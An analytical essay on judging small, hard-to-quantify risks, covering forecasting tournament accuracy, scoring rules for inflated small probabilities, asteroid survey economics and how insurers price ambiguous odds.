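By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than the educated public. Individually, however, they failed to beat two very simple methods, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it only weakly outperformed the no-change method and did not beat trend extrapolation.

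These simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The exception was AI, where progress surprised both groups, especially the superforecasters.

| AI result that occurred | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on the MATH test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on the MMLU test | 25% | 7.2% |
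| Score reached on the QuALITY test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A buyer could use results like these to decide whom to trust. The experts thought the Olympiad result was 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did, so on that question alone the buyer should multiply by 3.7 the odds that the experts understand AI better. If the four results were independent, the combined factor would be about 65. They aren't, because faster general progress in AI would produce all four, so the real factor is much closer to 3.7. On green technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

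None of this helps much in choosing between the long-run estimates. Across the tournament, the Institute found correlations close to zero between a person's short-run accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, and so far good forecasters have not been found to share one view of the danger. The test is weak, because it used only 38 questions and most had little to do with extinction.

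The tournament also measured how well people predicted one another's forecasts. Those who were best at this gave lower estimates of every risk. Some researchers use this skill as a proxy for accuracy when the outcome is decades away, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it worked well for predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. They object that the proxy works only if effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which it won't do if there is little evidence to find. Now that the Institute has published its medians, future participants can also score well by staying close to them, so later agreement may be very weak evidence of accuracy.

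The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a panel that regularly answers new questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, find that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty, so a range of best guesses leaves out much of the uncertainty experts report. In a round described in the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists returned to a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating a question can show whether forecasters change their minds as AI develops. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Institute's report on a later round, covers catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity as well as smaller AI accidents and losses from cybercrime. Forecasts of the smaller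 harms could be a closer test of whether someone understands the large ones than forecasts of hydrogen prices.

### Can a track record expose an inflated small probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a forecaster habitually overstates very small risks, no track record will reveal it. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different questions. They calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, it would take around a trillion.

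Most of that number comes from having the two forecasters answer different questions. G's floor matters for only 1% of events, and luck on the other 99% outweighs the difference it makes. In a real tournament, both could answer the same questions, and their scores would be identical wherever they agreed. Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case, but it can be worked out from their other assumptions.

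Let ε be G's floor and p the true probability of an event below it. If the event doesn't happen, F's logarithmic score beats G's by about ε − p. If it does happen, which has probability p, F's score is lower by ln(ε/p). F's expected lead on that question is therefore about

ε − p − p ln(ε/p)

Averaged over all questions, including those where the lead is zero, this comes to ε²/4. The variance of the lead is also about ε²/4. After N questions F is ahead by Nε²/4 on average, with a standard deviation of √(Nε²/4). F has roughly a 95% chance of being ahead when the average lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which requires

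N ≈ 4 × 1.645² / ε² ≈ 10.8 / ε²

With a floor of 1%, N is about 108,000, roughly a thousandth of the original figure. The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 80,000 instead of a trillion. Both numbers are approximate because only about five of the events below the floor would happen.

A better test would leave out common events. Suppose G reports the floor, ε, on every question, but the true probabilities are far lower. If G's forecasts were right for N independent events, the chance that none of them happened would be (1 − ε)^N. This falls below 5% when N reaches about 3/ε, or about 300 questions for a 1% floor.

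| G's floor | Different questions, logarithmic score | Same questions, logarithmic score | Only questions where G is far too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 million | 110,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 trillion | 11 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10²⁴ | 11 trillion | 3 million |

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that this kind of exaggeration is undetectable in general. A forecasting site could find 300 unrelated questions that its more pessimistic members rate at 1%, and see within a few years whether far fewer than the expected three events occur. They are right about the smallest probabilities, because no practical record could show whether someone who says one in a million should have said one in a billion. The running example's break-even probability of 1 in 5,000 lies in between. Testing whether events rated at that probability are really much rarer would take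 about 15,000 questions, which might be possible if many forecasters pooled their records.

Passing such a test would show that a forecaster doesn't generally exaggerate small risks. It would be weaker evidence about their forecasts of extinction, since they might judge coups and epidemics well but superintelligent machines badly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an excellent election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year.

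Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which later forecasts can't offset. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages people with a wide range of plausible estimates to report the high end, or more precisely the mean of the range, when their "true belief" might be closer to the median. This is an advantage for someone comparing expected losses, because expected loss is calculated from the mean.

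### Calibration and rounding

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they rate at 1% happen about 1% of the time. Superforecasters are roughly calibrated for likely and moderately unlikely political events, but there is little evidence about very small probabilities. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), which defends the research on superforecasters against Nassim Taleb and other critics who care most about extreme events, concedes that it is unclear how much the researchers' training methods improve judgements of rare, high-impact events. It also argues that the critics accept many false alarms to avoid a disaster, which is hard to justify without at least a tacit judgement of how likely the disaster is.

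For ordinary political questions, the evidence suggests that forecasters do better to give precise probabilities than rough grades such as "very unlikely". In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took nearly 900,000 geopolitical forecasts and rounded them to the broad grades that intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the finer distinctions had contained information. But these forecasters had news to follow and learned the outcome fairly soon, so the result doesn't show that anyone can distinguish 0.3% from 0.4% for an event in 2100.

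Rounding small probabilities can still lead to bad spending decisions. Someone who reports only whole percentages must call a risk of 1 in 1,000 either zero or 1%. Calling it zero would mean rejecting the $10 million measure, which breaks even at 0.02%, while calling it 1% would put the risk at fifty times that threshold. Rounding to the nearest power of ten is also crude, but it would usually still show whether the risk is above or below the break-even point.

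### What each forecasting method can support

Expert judgement is only one source of such numbers. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, compare the main methods and ask what people want the results for. A cost-benefit analysis needs a reasonably accurate probability, while setting priorities may need only a ranking. Sometimes a group needs only a provisional figure that everyone can accept so other work can continue. The ratings below are theirs, and the last column summarises their discussion.

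| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Most suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from past cases | High | Low | Natural hazards with a long record |
| Modelling chains of causes | High | Medium | Finding the cause that is cheapest to remove |
| One expert's judgement | Low | High | Drawing attention to a neglected danger |
| Averaging a survey | Medium | Low | A first look when little else exists |
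| Weighting experts by test questions | High | High | Subjects where experts can be tested |
| Delphi method | High | High | An agreed figure for joint work |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Medium | Near misses and warning signs |
| Superforecasting | Medium | Medium | Events within about a year |

A single expert's guess rates well for handling uncertainty mainly because people can produce a number however little they know, so the rating is no reason to trust the guess. The Delphi method asks experts for anonymous estimates over several rounds and shows them each other's reasons between rounds. Rowe and Beard recommend using it more widely for extinction risks. But experts can come to agree and still be wrong, and in a study of hepatitis C their estimates never converged. Weighting experts' estimates by how well they answer test questions has a better record than simple averaging, but Rowe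 and Beard doubt that anyone could write suitable test questions about human extinction.

Past data can mislead even when a method is rigorous. If a disaster has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, there is a 67% chance that a century of records will contain no example. Analysts also have to decide what to count. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) review 67 published estimates in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. Two of these estimate the risk that research on modified influenza viruses will cause a pandemic. Both multiply the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it spreads, yet they differ by more than seven orders of magnitude.

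Some figures were chosen for purposes other than prediction. Rowe and Beard report that Martin Hellman deliberately understated the risk of nuclear war so that more people would take his estimate seriously. The economist Nicholas Stern chose an extinction rate that would give the highest discount rate he thought defensible. A buyer who puts either number into a break-even calculation is using it in a way its author did not intend.

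Rowe and Beard also argue that a very wide range is no reason to ignore a risk. One model gave a 90% range of 0.001% to 7% for the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They argue that such a high upper limit is a reason to pay more attention to this risk than to others known to be small. That is right if the model's upper limit is credible, but careless modelling can also produce a high upper limit, so it is still necessary to check how the analysts got the range.

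### Hickman's defence of using the numbers

Molly Hickman, a co-author of the tournament paper who later worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, has defended such forecasts against Narayanan and Kapoor. She argues that policymakers will hear claims about the future anyway, and that claims made in words are harder to compare than numerical ones. When 23 NATO officers assigned probabilities to common phrases about likelihood, their answers varied widely. Two officials who call a danger "negligible" may disagree about its probability by a factor of a hundred without noticing.

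She also thinks forecasts are useful because they change. In mid-December 2021, the Metaculus community gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022. The figure was 45% in late January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion, while some newspapers were still saying it wouldn't happen. This is a good argument for putting numbers on unusual events when new evidence arrives every week. It helps less with extinction risks, where the tournament's participants argued for months and hardly changed their forecasts.

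Hickman's third argument is that numerical forecasts make people accountable, because those who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress should lose influence. This argument works for forecasts of AI progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such forecasts can inform policy if the questions are well defined. The tournament gives little support for extending the argument to forecasts of extinction, because neither side of the dispute over extinction risk was more accurate in the short run.

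Her strongest point concerns warning signs. She suggests asking people how their estimate would change if, for example, an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. In her illustration, a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, gives the attack a 1% chance, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. But these answers can't all be right. Where X is the catastrophe and A is the attack,

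P(X) ≥ P(A) × P(X | A) = 0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

The sceptic's answers imply a risk at least ten times the stated one in a million. No scoring rule could have revealed a problem with the original estimate within a lifetime, but two further questions show that it conflicts with the sceptic's other beliefs. The check doesn't show which answer is wrong. The sceptic could restore consistency by lowering the one in a thousand, but would then have to explain why such an attack should cause so little alarm.

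## Asteroid surveys as a test case

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against the outcome, but astronomers can count the asteroids that might cause it. People on both sides of the argument about poorly estimated risks therefore cite asteroid surveys. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, offers them as an answer to those who doubt that anyone can predictably protect humanity's long-term future, while admitting that the death tolls in the calculation are only illustrative. Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroids as an exception, a rare disaster whose probability people can calculate. The foundation Open Philanthropy (2013) similarly called the risk "extremely quantifiable". Each side is right about part of the estimate, because when governments began paying for surveys, astronomers knew roughly how often asteroids of each size hit the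 Earth but not how many people an impact would kill.

### What astronomers knew and what they guessed

There are two independent ways to work out how often asteroids hit. As Morrison (2002), in *Dealing with the impact hazard*, explains, astronomers can count craters on the Moon, or they can count the asteroids that now come near the Earth and calculate how often such bodies should collide with it. Chapman (2002), in *Impact lethality and risks in today's world*, writes that specialists' figures rarely differ by more than a factor of a few, and often by less than two. In the best-known dispute, the number of near-Earth asteroids over 1 km across was somewhere between 700 and 1,200. The impact rates have also stayed within a factor of a few for about 3.5 billion years. Chapman gives these chances:

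| Diameter | Chance of an impact in a year | Chance in a century | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Tsunami larger than any in recorded history |
| 2 km | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | End of civilisation |
| 10–15 km | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | Mass extinction like that of the dinosaurs |

The last column is much less certain than the others. In *The Impact Hazard*, Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993) saw virtually no risk from bodies with an energy below 10 megatons, because few of them get through the atmosphere. Scientists could estimate the damage from somewhat larger impacts by scaling up from nuclear tests, but the tests don't show how large an impact must be to ruin harvests around the world. Boslough adds that there may be no single threshold. One asteroid might start fires whose soot blocks the sunlight, while another of the same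 size might land in a deep ocean and have little effect elsewhere.

In 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison combined the firm and the weak parts in a paper in *Nature*, which Boslough describes as the first comprehensive risk assessment for asteroids and comets. If f(D) is the yearly frequency of impacts by bodies of diameter D, and K(D) is the average number of deaths from one of them, then

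expected deaths per year = ∫ f(D) K(D) dD

For K(D), they used the nuclear-test figures for diameters up to about 1.5 km. They assumed that larger impacts would cause a global catastrophe killing at least a quarter of humanity, and that the largest would kill everyone. The estimated total was about 3,000 deaths a year.

Most of that total depends on where the threshold lies. In Chapman's table, an asteroid ten times as wide hits about a hundred times less often, so the frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the diameter. An impact by a body of 1.5 km or more should therefore happen about once in 560,000 years. If it killed a quarter of the 5.5 billion people alive in the early 1990s, the average would be about 2,400 deaths a year. The average rises to 5,500 with a threshold of 1 km and falls to about 600 with a threshold of 3 km. This is a ninefold range, whereas the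 different estimates of the number of asteroids changed the result by less than a factor of two.

No year looks like this average. No asteroid is confirmed to have killed anyone, and nearly every future year will also have no deaths. In Boslough's example, an impact that happens once in a million years and kills 100 million people adds 100 deaths a year to the total. Ball's *Beware bolts from the blue* reported Chapman and Morrison's finding as a chance of dying in an impact equal to that of dying in a plane crash. But planes crash every year, so anyone can check the average for plane crashes against the records. Averaging also gives a billion deaths at once the same weight as a billion spread over half a million years, although only the first could end a civilisation.

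### The surveys and the fall in assessed risk

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro wrote that an impact by a 1.5 km asteroid would probably kill more than a billion people, and that a better assessment of the danger was worth having because it was so cheap. They described a proposal called Spaceguard, which would have used six telescopes around the world to look for asteroids at least 1 km across. In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90% of these asteroids within ten years. Boslough points out that they were also the easiest to start with, because they are the brightest near-Earth asteroids and there are only about 1,000 of them.

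NASA missed the 2008 deadline, but by September 2011 astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981, or 93%. None of the 911 threatens the Earth in the next few centuries.

The expected number of deaths fell substantially, but accounts give different starting figures. Open Philanthropy collected 2003 figures from a NASA expert team and 2010 figures from the US National Research Council. Lakdawalla (2012), in *DPS 2012*, reports a lower pair of figures that the asteroid researcher Alan Harris presented at a scientific meeting.

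| Estimate | Deaths a year without surveys | Deaths a year after the large asteroids were mostly found |
|---|---|---|
| Boslough, starting from Chapman and Morrison | 3,000 | About 100 |
| NASA expert team | About 1,000 | 155 (range 36 to 813) |
| National Research Council | Over 1,000 | 91 |
| Harris | 250 | 64 |

The average fell from 3,000 to 1,000 because astronomers had lowered their estimate of how many large asteroids exist and raised their estimate of the size needed for a global catastrophe, not because they had found more asteroids. Lakdawalla doesn't say why Harris started from 250, but further changes of the same kind would be enough to explain it. On the scaling used above, doubling the size threshold would cut the average to a quarter, from 1,000 to 250.

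The difference affects how much credit the surveys deserve. They reduced expected deaths by more than 900 a year on the Research Council's figures, but by 186 on Harris's. Subtracting Boslough's 100 from the original 3,000 would overstate their effect, because part of that drop comes from later corrections to the estimate. Estimates of the remaining risk are closer together, from 64 to 155 expected deaths a year. However, the range around the NASA team's figure spans a factor of more than 20, mostly because of doubt about global catastrophes.

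### Whether finding nothing is evidence

Boslough distinguishes the intrinsic probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a given period, which is either zero or one because its orbit is already set, from the assessed risk, which depends on what people know. Finding an asteroid can change the assessed risk but not the orbit, just as pedestrians who look both ways learn whether to wait without changing the path of any car.

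Commenters on the LessWrong post *Where I've changed my mind on my approach* argued about whether the surveys had reduced the risk. One said that finding no asteroid on a collision course had only stopped the risk estimate from going up. He compared this to a driver seeing no car heading straight at him, which hardly changes the driver's chance of an accident that year. Others replied that if finding such an asteroid would raise the estimate, finding none must lower it.

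The reply is correct, and the size of the change depends on how much of the danger the search covers. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a large asteroid will hit within a century. Let c be the share of that probability that comes from asteroids the search would find. If the search finds none on a collision course, then

P(impact | none found) = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

Newberry takes p to be 1 in 5,000. If c is 95%, the probability after the search is about 1 in 100,000. Newberry cites Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 120,000 for the remaining risk. c is high for asteroids because astronomers can calculate the orbits of the large ones for a century or more ahead. It is close to zero for the driver's glance, which covers a few seconds of a year on the road.

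The two possible findings of an asteroid survey have very unequal effects on the estimated probability of an impact. Discovering an asteroid on course to hit Earth would have raised it from 1 in 5,000 to almost one, while discovering none lowered it by only 0.019 percentage points. That small drop still cut the probability to a twentieth of its earlier value. Expected loss is proportional to the probability, so it fell by the same factor, as did the most that anyone should pay to remove the remaining risk. The lower probability applies only to the period for which astronomers have calculated the orbits, and the long-run rate of impacts has not changed.

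It also applies only to objects that the surveys can see. Long-period comets spend most of their time far from the Sun, and one might reach the Earth less than a year after anyone noticed it. The NASA team put the threat from comets at about 1% of that from asteroids, while Newberry's figures imply about 4%. Either way, comets were a minor part of the threat before the surveys, but on Newberry's figures they are now about as dangerous as the asteroids not yet found.

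Marks (2022), in *The Worst Case*, objects to calling the surveys risk reduction. He argues that finding more harmless asteroids does nothing to stop an object that is on its way, and that only a working defence can. This is true of the intrinsic probability of an impact, but nobody setting a budget knows that probability, so they have to use the assessed one. Marks wants defences ready now against a comet or asteroid 10 km across, and says that even a trillion dollars would be affordable. The only mature technology for this is nuclear explosives, which he admits are dangerous in themselves. He also cites Sagan and Ostro's warning that any method of deflecting a large asteroid could do great damage in the wrong hands. The defences he proposes could therefore cause a disaster themselves, a risk that telescopes mostly avoid.

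### What a death averted costs

An asteroid survey saves lives only if it finds an asteroid on a collision course and the warning allows people to deflect it or get out of the way. If no asteroid is coming, the survey may lower the assessed risk, but it saves no one because everyone would have survived without it. Before the survey begins, the expected number of lives saved is therefore the expected deaths from asteroids that it would find, multiplied by the chance that a warning would prevent those deaths.

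Harris calculated the next step, which was to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids over 140 m. He expected this to take 16 years, cost about $1 billion and reduce the average from 64 deaths a year to 33. The cost per death averted is

($1 billion / 16) / (64 − 33) = $62.5 million / 31 ≈ $2 million

Lakdawalla reports that asteroid surveys are relatively expensive as insurance, and Harris thought the science was a better reason to pay for them. But US agencies commonly value preventing a death at about $9 million. At an assumed value of $10 million, the programme breaks even if it averts about 6 deaths a year, a fifth of the number Harris projected.

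His figure of $2 million per death averted assumes that warning always prevents the deaths, which lowers the estimate. If warning worked only 5% of the time, the cost would be $40 million per death averted, and the programme would fail the test. He also assumes that the benefit lasts 16 years, which raises the estimate, because a catalogue of orbits stays useful for much longer. If the full reduction lasted a century, the programme would avert 3,100 deaths at about $320,000 each. With both changes, the cost is about $6.5 million per death averted, and the programme passes.

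Newberry judged the surveys already completed, using the formula

cost per life saved = cost / (P × D × A)

where P is the chance of an impact in the next century by an asteroid between 1 and 10 km across, D is the number of deaths, and A is the chance that warning prevents them. The cost to 2021 was about $600 million. P was 1 in 5,000, D was 1.9 billion (a quarter of the average population expected over the century) and A was 5%, which Newberry calls a placeholder. The result is about $31,600 per life.

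That figure relies on the old baseline. A 1-in-5,000 chance of 1.9 billion deaths in a century averages 3,800 deaths a year, more than Chapman and Morrison's total. With Harris's 250 a year, the same formula gives $480,000 per life. This is still far below $10 million, so the case for the original surveys holds even when the estimated danger is cut to a fifteenth.

Newberry also estimates that finding and ruling out the remaining large asteroids would cost $1.2 billion, or about $75,000 per life. This calculation omits A, so it assumes that all 16,000 expected deaths disappear. The results are easier to compare when the treatment of warning is the same:

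| Work | Cost per life if warning always works | Cost per life if warning works 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys up to 2021 (Newberry) | $1,600 | $31,600 |
| Finishing the search for large asteroids (Newberry) | $75,000 | $1.5 million |
| Finding 90% of those over 140 m (Harris) | $2 million | $40 million |

The top two rows cover a century of benefits, and the bottom row covers 16 years. Even so, early spending clearly bought much more benefit per dollar than later spending will, because the early surveys looked for a small number of bright objects that posed most of the risk.

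Jason Matheny's estimate considers only extinction. As Marks describes it, Matheny assumed a 1-in-a-million chance of an extinction-size impact over a century, a world population of 10 billion, and a detection and deflection system costing up to $20 billion. If humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years, the system costs $4,000 per year of life saved. A perfectly reliable system would cost $2,000, so the result implies that the system removes half the risk. US health programmes often pay up to $100,000 for a year of life. However, Matheny's result includes people not yet born, and the cost per year of life falls without limit the longer humanity is assumed to last. Newberry's result is similarly sensitive to assumptions about the future, at $18,000 per life if humanity stays on Earth and about 500 million lives per dollar if it fills the Solar System.

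Whether these prices are good depends on what else the money could do. Newberry notes that the most effective charities save a life for about $3,500. Boslough mentions a Mediterranean rescue programme that saved migrants for about $1,000 each. By those standards even the original surveys were expensive, unless one counts future generations or assumes that warning always works.

### How the risk from 2024 YR4 rose and then vanished

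Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a speculative risk is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers discovered in December 2024. It was 40 to 90 m wide, large enough to destroy a city, and the first calculations of its orbit left an impact in December 2032 possible. According to TGRT Haber's *NASA'dan Dünya için hayati karar*, the probability of impact reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and fell to 0.36% by 21 February. Further measurements effectively ruled out an impact in 2032.

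The rise was justified. Early observations leave a wide range of positions where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact, and the chance of an impact is roughly the share of that range that the Earth takes up. If the range is 1.3 million km wide and all positions in it are equally likely, the chance is 1%, because the Earth is about 13,000 km across. If new observations narrow the range to 420,000 km and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Halving that range would either double the chance or, if the Earth is now outside, reduce it to zero. Most asteroids that reach 3.1% will therefore miss, but about 3 in 100 should hit.

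The probability of an impact was again easier to calculate than the harm. In a post for Econlib (2025), the economist David Henderson multiplied the 3.1% chance of impact by the share of the Earth's surface that is land and by the tenth of that land with more than 50 people per square mile. This gave a 1-in-1,112 chance of hitting a populated area. But he averaged over the whole planet, although astronomers already knew the strip where the asteroid might land. It included Mumbai, Lagos and Bogotá, and about 110 million people lived in the danger area. A reader estimated 1,259 deaths by assuming that the asteroid would destroy 100 square miles of average population density, but the reader's inputs give 126.

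Sometimes the decision to deflect an asteroid can't wait until the probability of impact is settled. At the meeting where Harris spoke, Steve Chesley of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory objected that discovering an asteroid usually shows quickly that it is safe, but rarely proves that it is dangerous. He gave the example of 2011 AG5, which then had a 0.2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2040. It could do so only if it first passed through a region of space 365 km wide in 2023. A spacecraft would have had to shift it by 365 km before that date, but by the width of the Earth afterwards. Chesley recommended waiting for better observations in 2013, which he thought had a 90% chance of showing that it would miss, and starting a mission only if they did not. Astronomers later ruled out that impact too.

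### The search for smaller asteroids

In 2005 the US Congress set the goal whose cost Harris had estimated: finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids over 140 m by 2020. The National Research Council thought NASA, which was then spending about $20 million a year, would need $50 million a year to reach it even by 2030. By 2021 the budget for planetary defence had grown to $150 million. But Lrytas' *Jau renka kosminį asteroidų derlių* (2026) reports that only about 40% of these asteroids have been found. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* puts the total at roughly 25,000.

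Two instruments should find most of the rest. One is NEO Surveyor, a $1.2 billion NASA space telescope that will detect the heat of asteroids, including dark ones and those that ground telescopes miss in the Sun's glare. NASA aims to find two thirds of asteroids over 140 m within five years of launch and 90% within 10 to 12. Global Science's *Un nuovo 'investigatore' di asteroidi* reports that the telescope is in testing and will launch no earlier than September 2027. On this schedule, NASA would meet the 2005 goal in the late 2030s, about ten years later than Harris expected.

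The other instrument is the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which surveys the whole southern sky for many kinds of astronomy. In April 2026 astronomers announced that its test observations had revealed more than 11,000 new asteroids. Discover's *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Recently Spotted Around 11,000 Asteroids* (2026) says that 33 of them come near the Earth, and Lrytas reports that none of those is dangerous. According to Space Daily's *There are millions of objects in our own solar system* (2026), the main ten-year survey was still months away in June. Supercluster's undated *The Vera Rubin Observatory Might Accidentally Save the World* describes the survey as under way.

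Lrytas expects Rubin to raise the share found to about 70%. NEO Surveyor's protective value would then come mainly from raising that share from 70% to 90%, plus any benefit from finding dangerous asteroids sooner. This is much less than the gain from 40% to 90%, and the mission costs more than Harris's whole programme.

### What does not carry over to other risks

The asteroid case shows that a government can sensibly spend money to reduce a risk even when nobody knows the likely death toll to within a factor of ten. But the case had several advantages that other poorly estimated risks lack.

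The surveys cost $600 million over a quarter of a century, which was cheap enough to make them worth funding even on Harris's low baseline and with a 5% chance that warning would help. For a measure that costs thousands of times as much, the same uncertainty about deaths could determine whether it is worth funding.

Because asteroids follow regular physical laws, craters from billions of years ago are good evidence about the rate of impacts in the next century, and counting the asteroids in the sky provides an independent check. Engineered diseases and advanced AI have no similar record, and a single election could change the likelihood of nuclear war.

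Asteroids also don't adapt to defences, whereas a terrorist or a hostile state may look for whatever a defence has missed. Other people become involved only when someone tries to deflect an asteroid. Marks gives the example of an American mission that moves the impact point across Moscow while pushing the asteroid off its collision course with the Earth.

Finally, the search for large asteroids could end. Astronomers could estimate how many there were, so they knew when they had found 93% of them, and therefore knew c in the formula above. New ones appear too slowly to matter within a century. People searching for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, or for natural viruses that could cause a pandemic, may also find nothing alarming, but they can't say what share of the danger their search covered. If that share is 10%, finding nothing lowers the risk by only about a tenth.

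## How insurers and investors treat risks they cannot quantify

Insurers set prices for risks that nobody has measured well, and they lose money when those prices are too low. Most of the evidence shows that they respond to vague odds by charging more, selling less or refusing to sell at all. If vague odds were a good reason to ignore a danger, they would sell cheap protection against it. Some of their reasons concern the danger, but others concern the company and would not apply to a government.

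### What insurers charge when the odds are vague

Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, asked people with economic training, including professional actuaries, to price insurance both as customers and as companies. When a loss was unlikely, people in both roles gave higher prices if its probability was vague, and companies were more averse to vagueness than customers. The effect shrank as the loss became more likely, and for very likely losses customers preferred vague odds.

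Pricing a large risk usually involves actuaries, who recommend a premium; underwriters, who decide whether to sell the policy and at what price; and reinsurers, who sell cover to the insurance company itself. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros surveyed all three groups in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (1993). Each group wanted considerably higher premiums when experts disagreed about the probability of a loss or when its size was uncertain. Some respondents volunteered that they would rather not insure such risks.

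Notes that two actuaries wrote on their questionnaires show how they priced ambiguous risks. One priced a $100,000 loss with an ambiguous probability of 1%. He multiplied the expected loss of $1,000 by 100/70 and rounded up to $1,450. The other priced a 35% chance of the same loss at its expected value, $35,000, when the probability was well established. When it was ambiguous, he multiplied by a "conf factor" of 1.25 and asked for $43,750.

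Kunreuther and colleagues point out that underwriters may not realise the actuary has already added a margin. If an underwriter added another 25% to the second actuary's figure, the price would be about $54,700, or 56% above the expected loss. An outsider who took the premium as an estimate of the expected loss would overestimate the loss by that much.

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested whether the source of the ambiguity matters. They asked 80 people at US insurers, nearly two thirds of them actuaries, to imagine a company covering 1,000 homes against fire, flood or hurricane. Each severely damaged home would cost the company $100,000. Two modelling firms either agreed that the yearly probability of severe damage was 1%, agreed only that it was between 0.5% and 2%, or disagreed, with one firm confidently giving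 0.5% and the other 2%. Each participant priced three of the nine combinations of hazard and forecast, leaving out administrative costs.

| Experts' estimates | Geometric mean premium | Median premium | Expected loss at the plain average | Geometric mean premium divided by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 1% | $1,281 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1.28 |
| Both say 0.5% to 2% | $1,596 | $1,500 | $1,250 | 1.28 |
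| One says 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,668 | $1,925 | $1,250 | 1.33 |

Premiums were 25% higher than for a 1% risk when the experts agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%, and 30% higher when they disagreed. Cabantous and colleagues treat these increases as aversion to ambiguity, because the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2% is 1%. But expected loss depends on the arithmetic mean, which is 1.25%, so an insurer with no aversion to ambiguity would also have charged 25% more.

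A second test used the plain average, but with an expected loss of $1,125 instead of $1,250. With the correct figure, the average margin above expected loss is $632 when the experts agree on 1%, $857 for the range and $823 for the disagreement. The median margins are zero, $250 and $675. Some extra charge for ambiguity therefore seems to remain, but it is smaller than the headline figures suggest and depends on how one averages the answers.

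Cabantous and colleagues expected insurers to charge more when modelling firms disagreed than when they agreed on a range, because at least one firm must be wrong if they disagree. Across all three hazards, the difference was under 5% and could have been due to chance. For fires, insurers charged slightly less when the firms disagreed, even though they trusted the firms less. All the insurers thought the firms were competent when both estimated 1%, but only 60% thought so when the firms disagreed.

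For hurricanes, 52% of the insurers found it unusual for both firms to give the same exact probability, while 32% found it unusual for them to give the same range. Insurers know that hurricane models rest on disputed assumptions, so an exact figure can seem less believable than a range.

### Competition and the buyer's side

In a laboratory market from the same period as the early surveys, ambiguity had no effect on insurance prices. Some participants faced a small chance of a loss and could buy insurance from others in an open auction. Prices moved close to the expected loss over a wide range of probabilities and amounts, whether or not participants knew the exact probability.

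Surveys record what each insurer would like to charge, but in a competitive market a seller who minds ambiguity less can undercut the others. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how insurers think than of what customers pay, especially where many companies compete. The laboratory market left out much of what makes real catastrophes hard to insure, because its losses were independent, whereas one hurricane can damage every house in a town.

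The amounts buyers will pay can be even less informative. Schade and colleagues, in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012), ran an insurance experiment with large sums at stake and very small probabilities of loss. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the odds were vague, fewer people refused to pay, and those who would pay offered more. But a thousandfold increase in an ambiguous probability had almost no effect on what people would pay. Worry predicted their offers much better than their own estimates of the probability did.

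In the running example, where a $10 million measure halves the chance of a $100 billion loss, the highest estimate of that chance is also a thousand times the lowest. Members of the public asked how much they would pay for the measure might therefore give about the same answer whether the chance was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100, even though the measure is worth far more than $10 million only at the higher chance and would waste money at the lower one.

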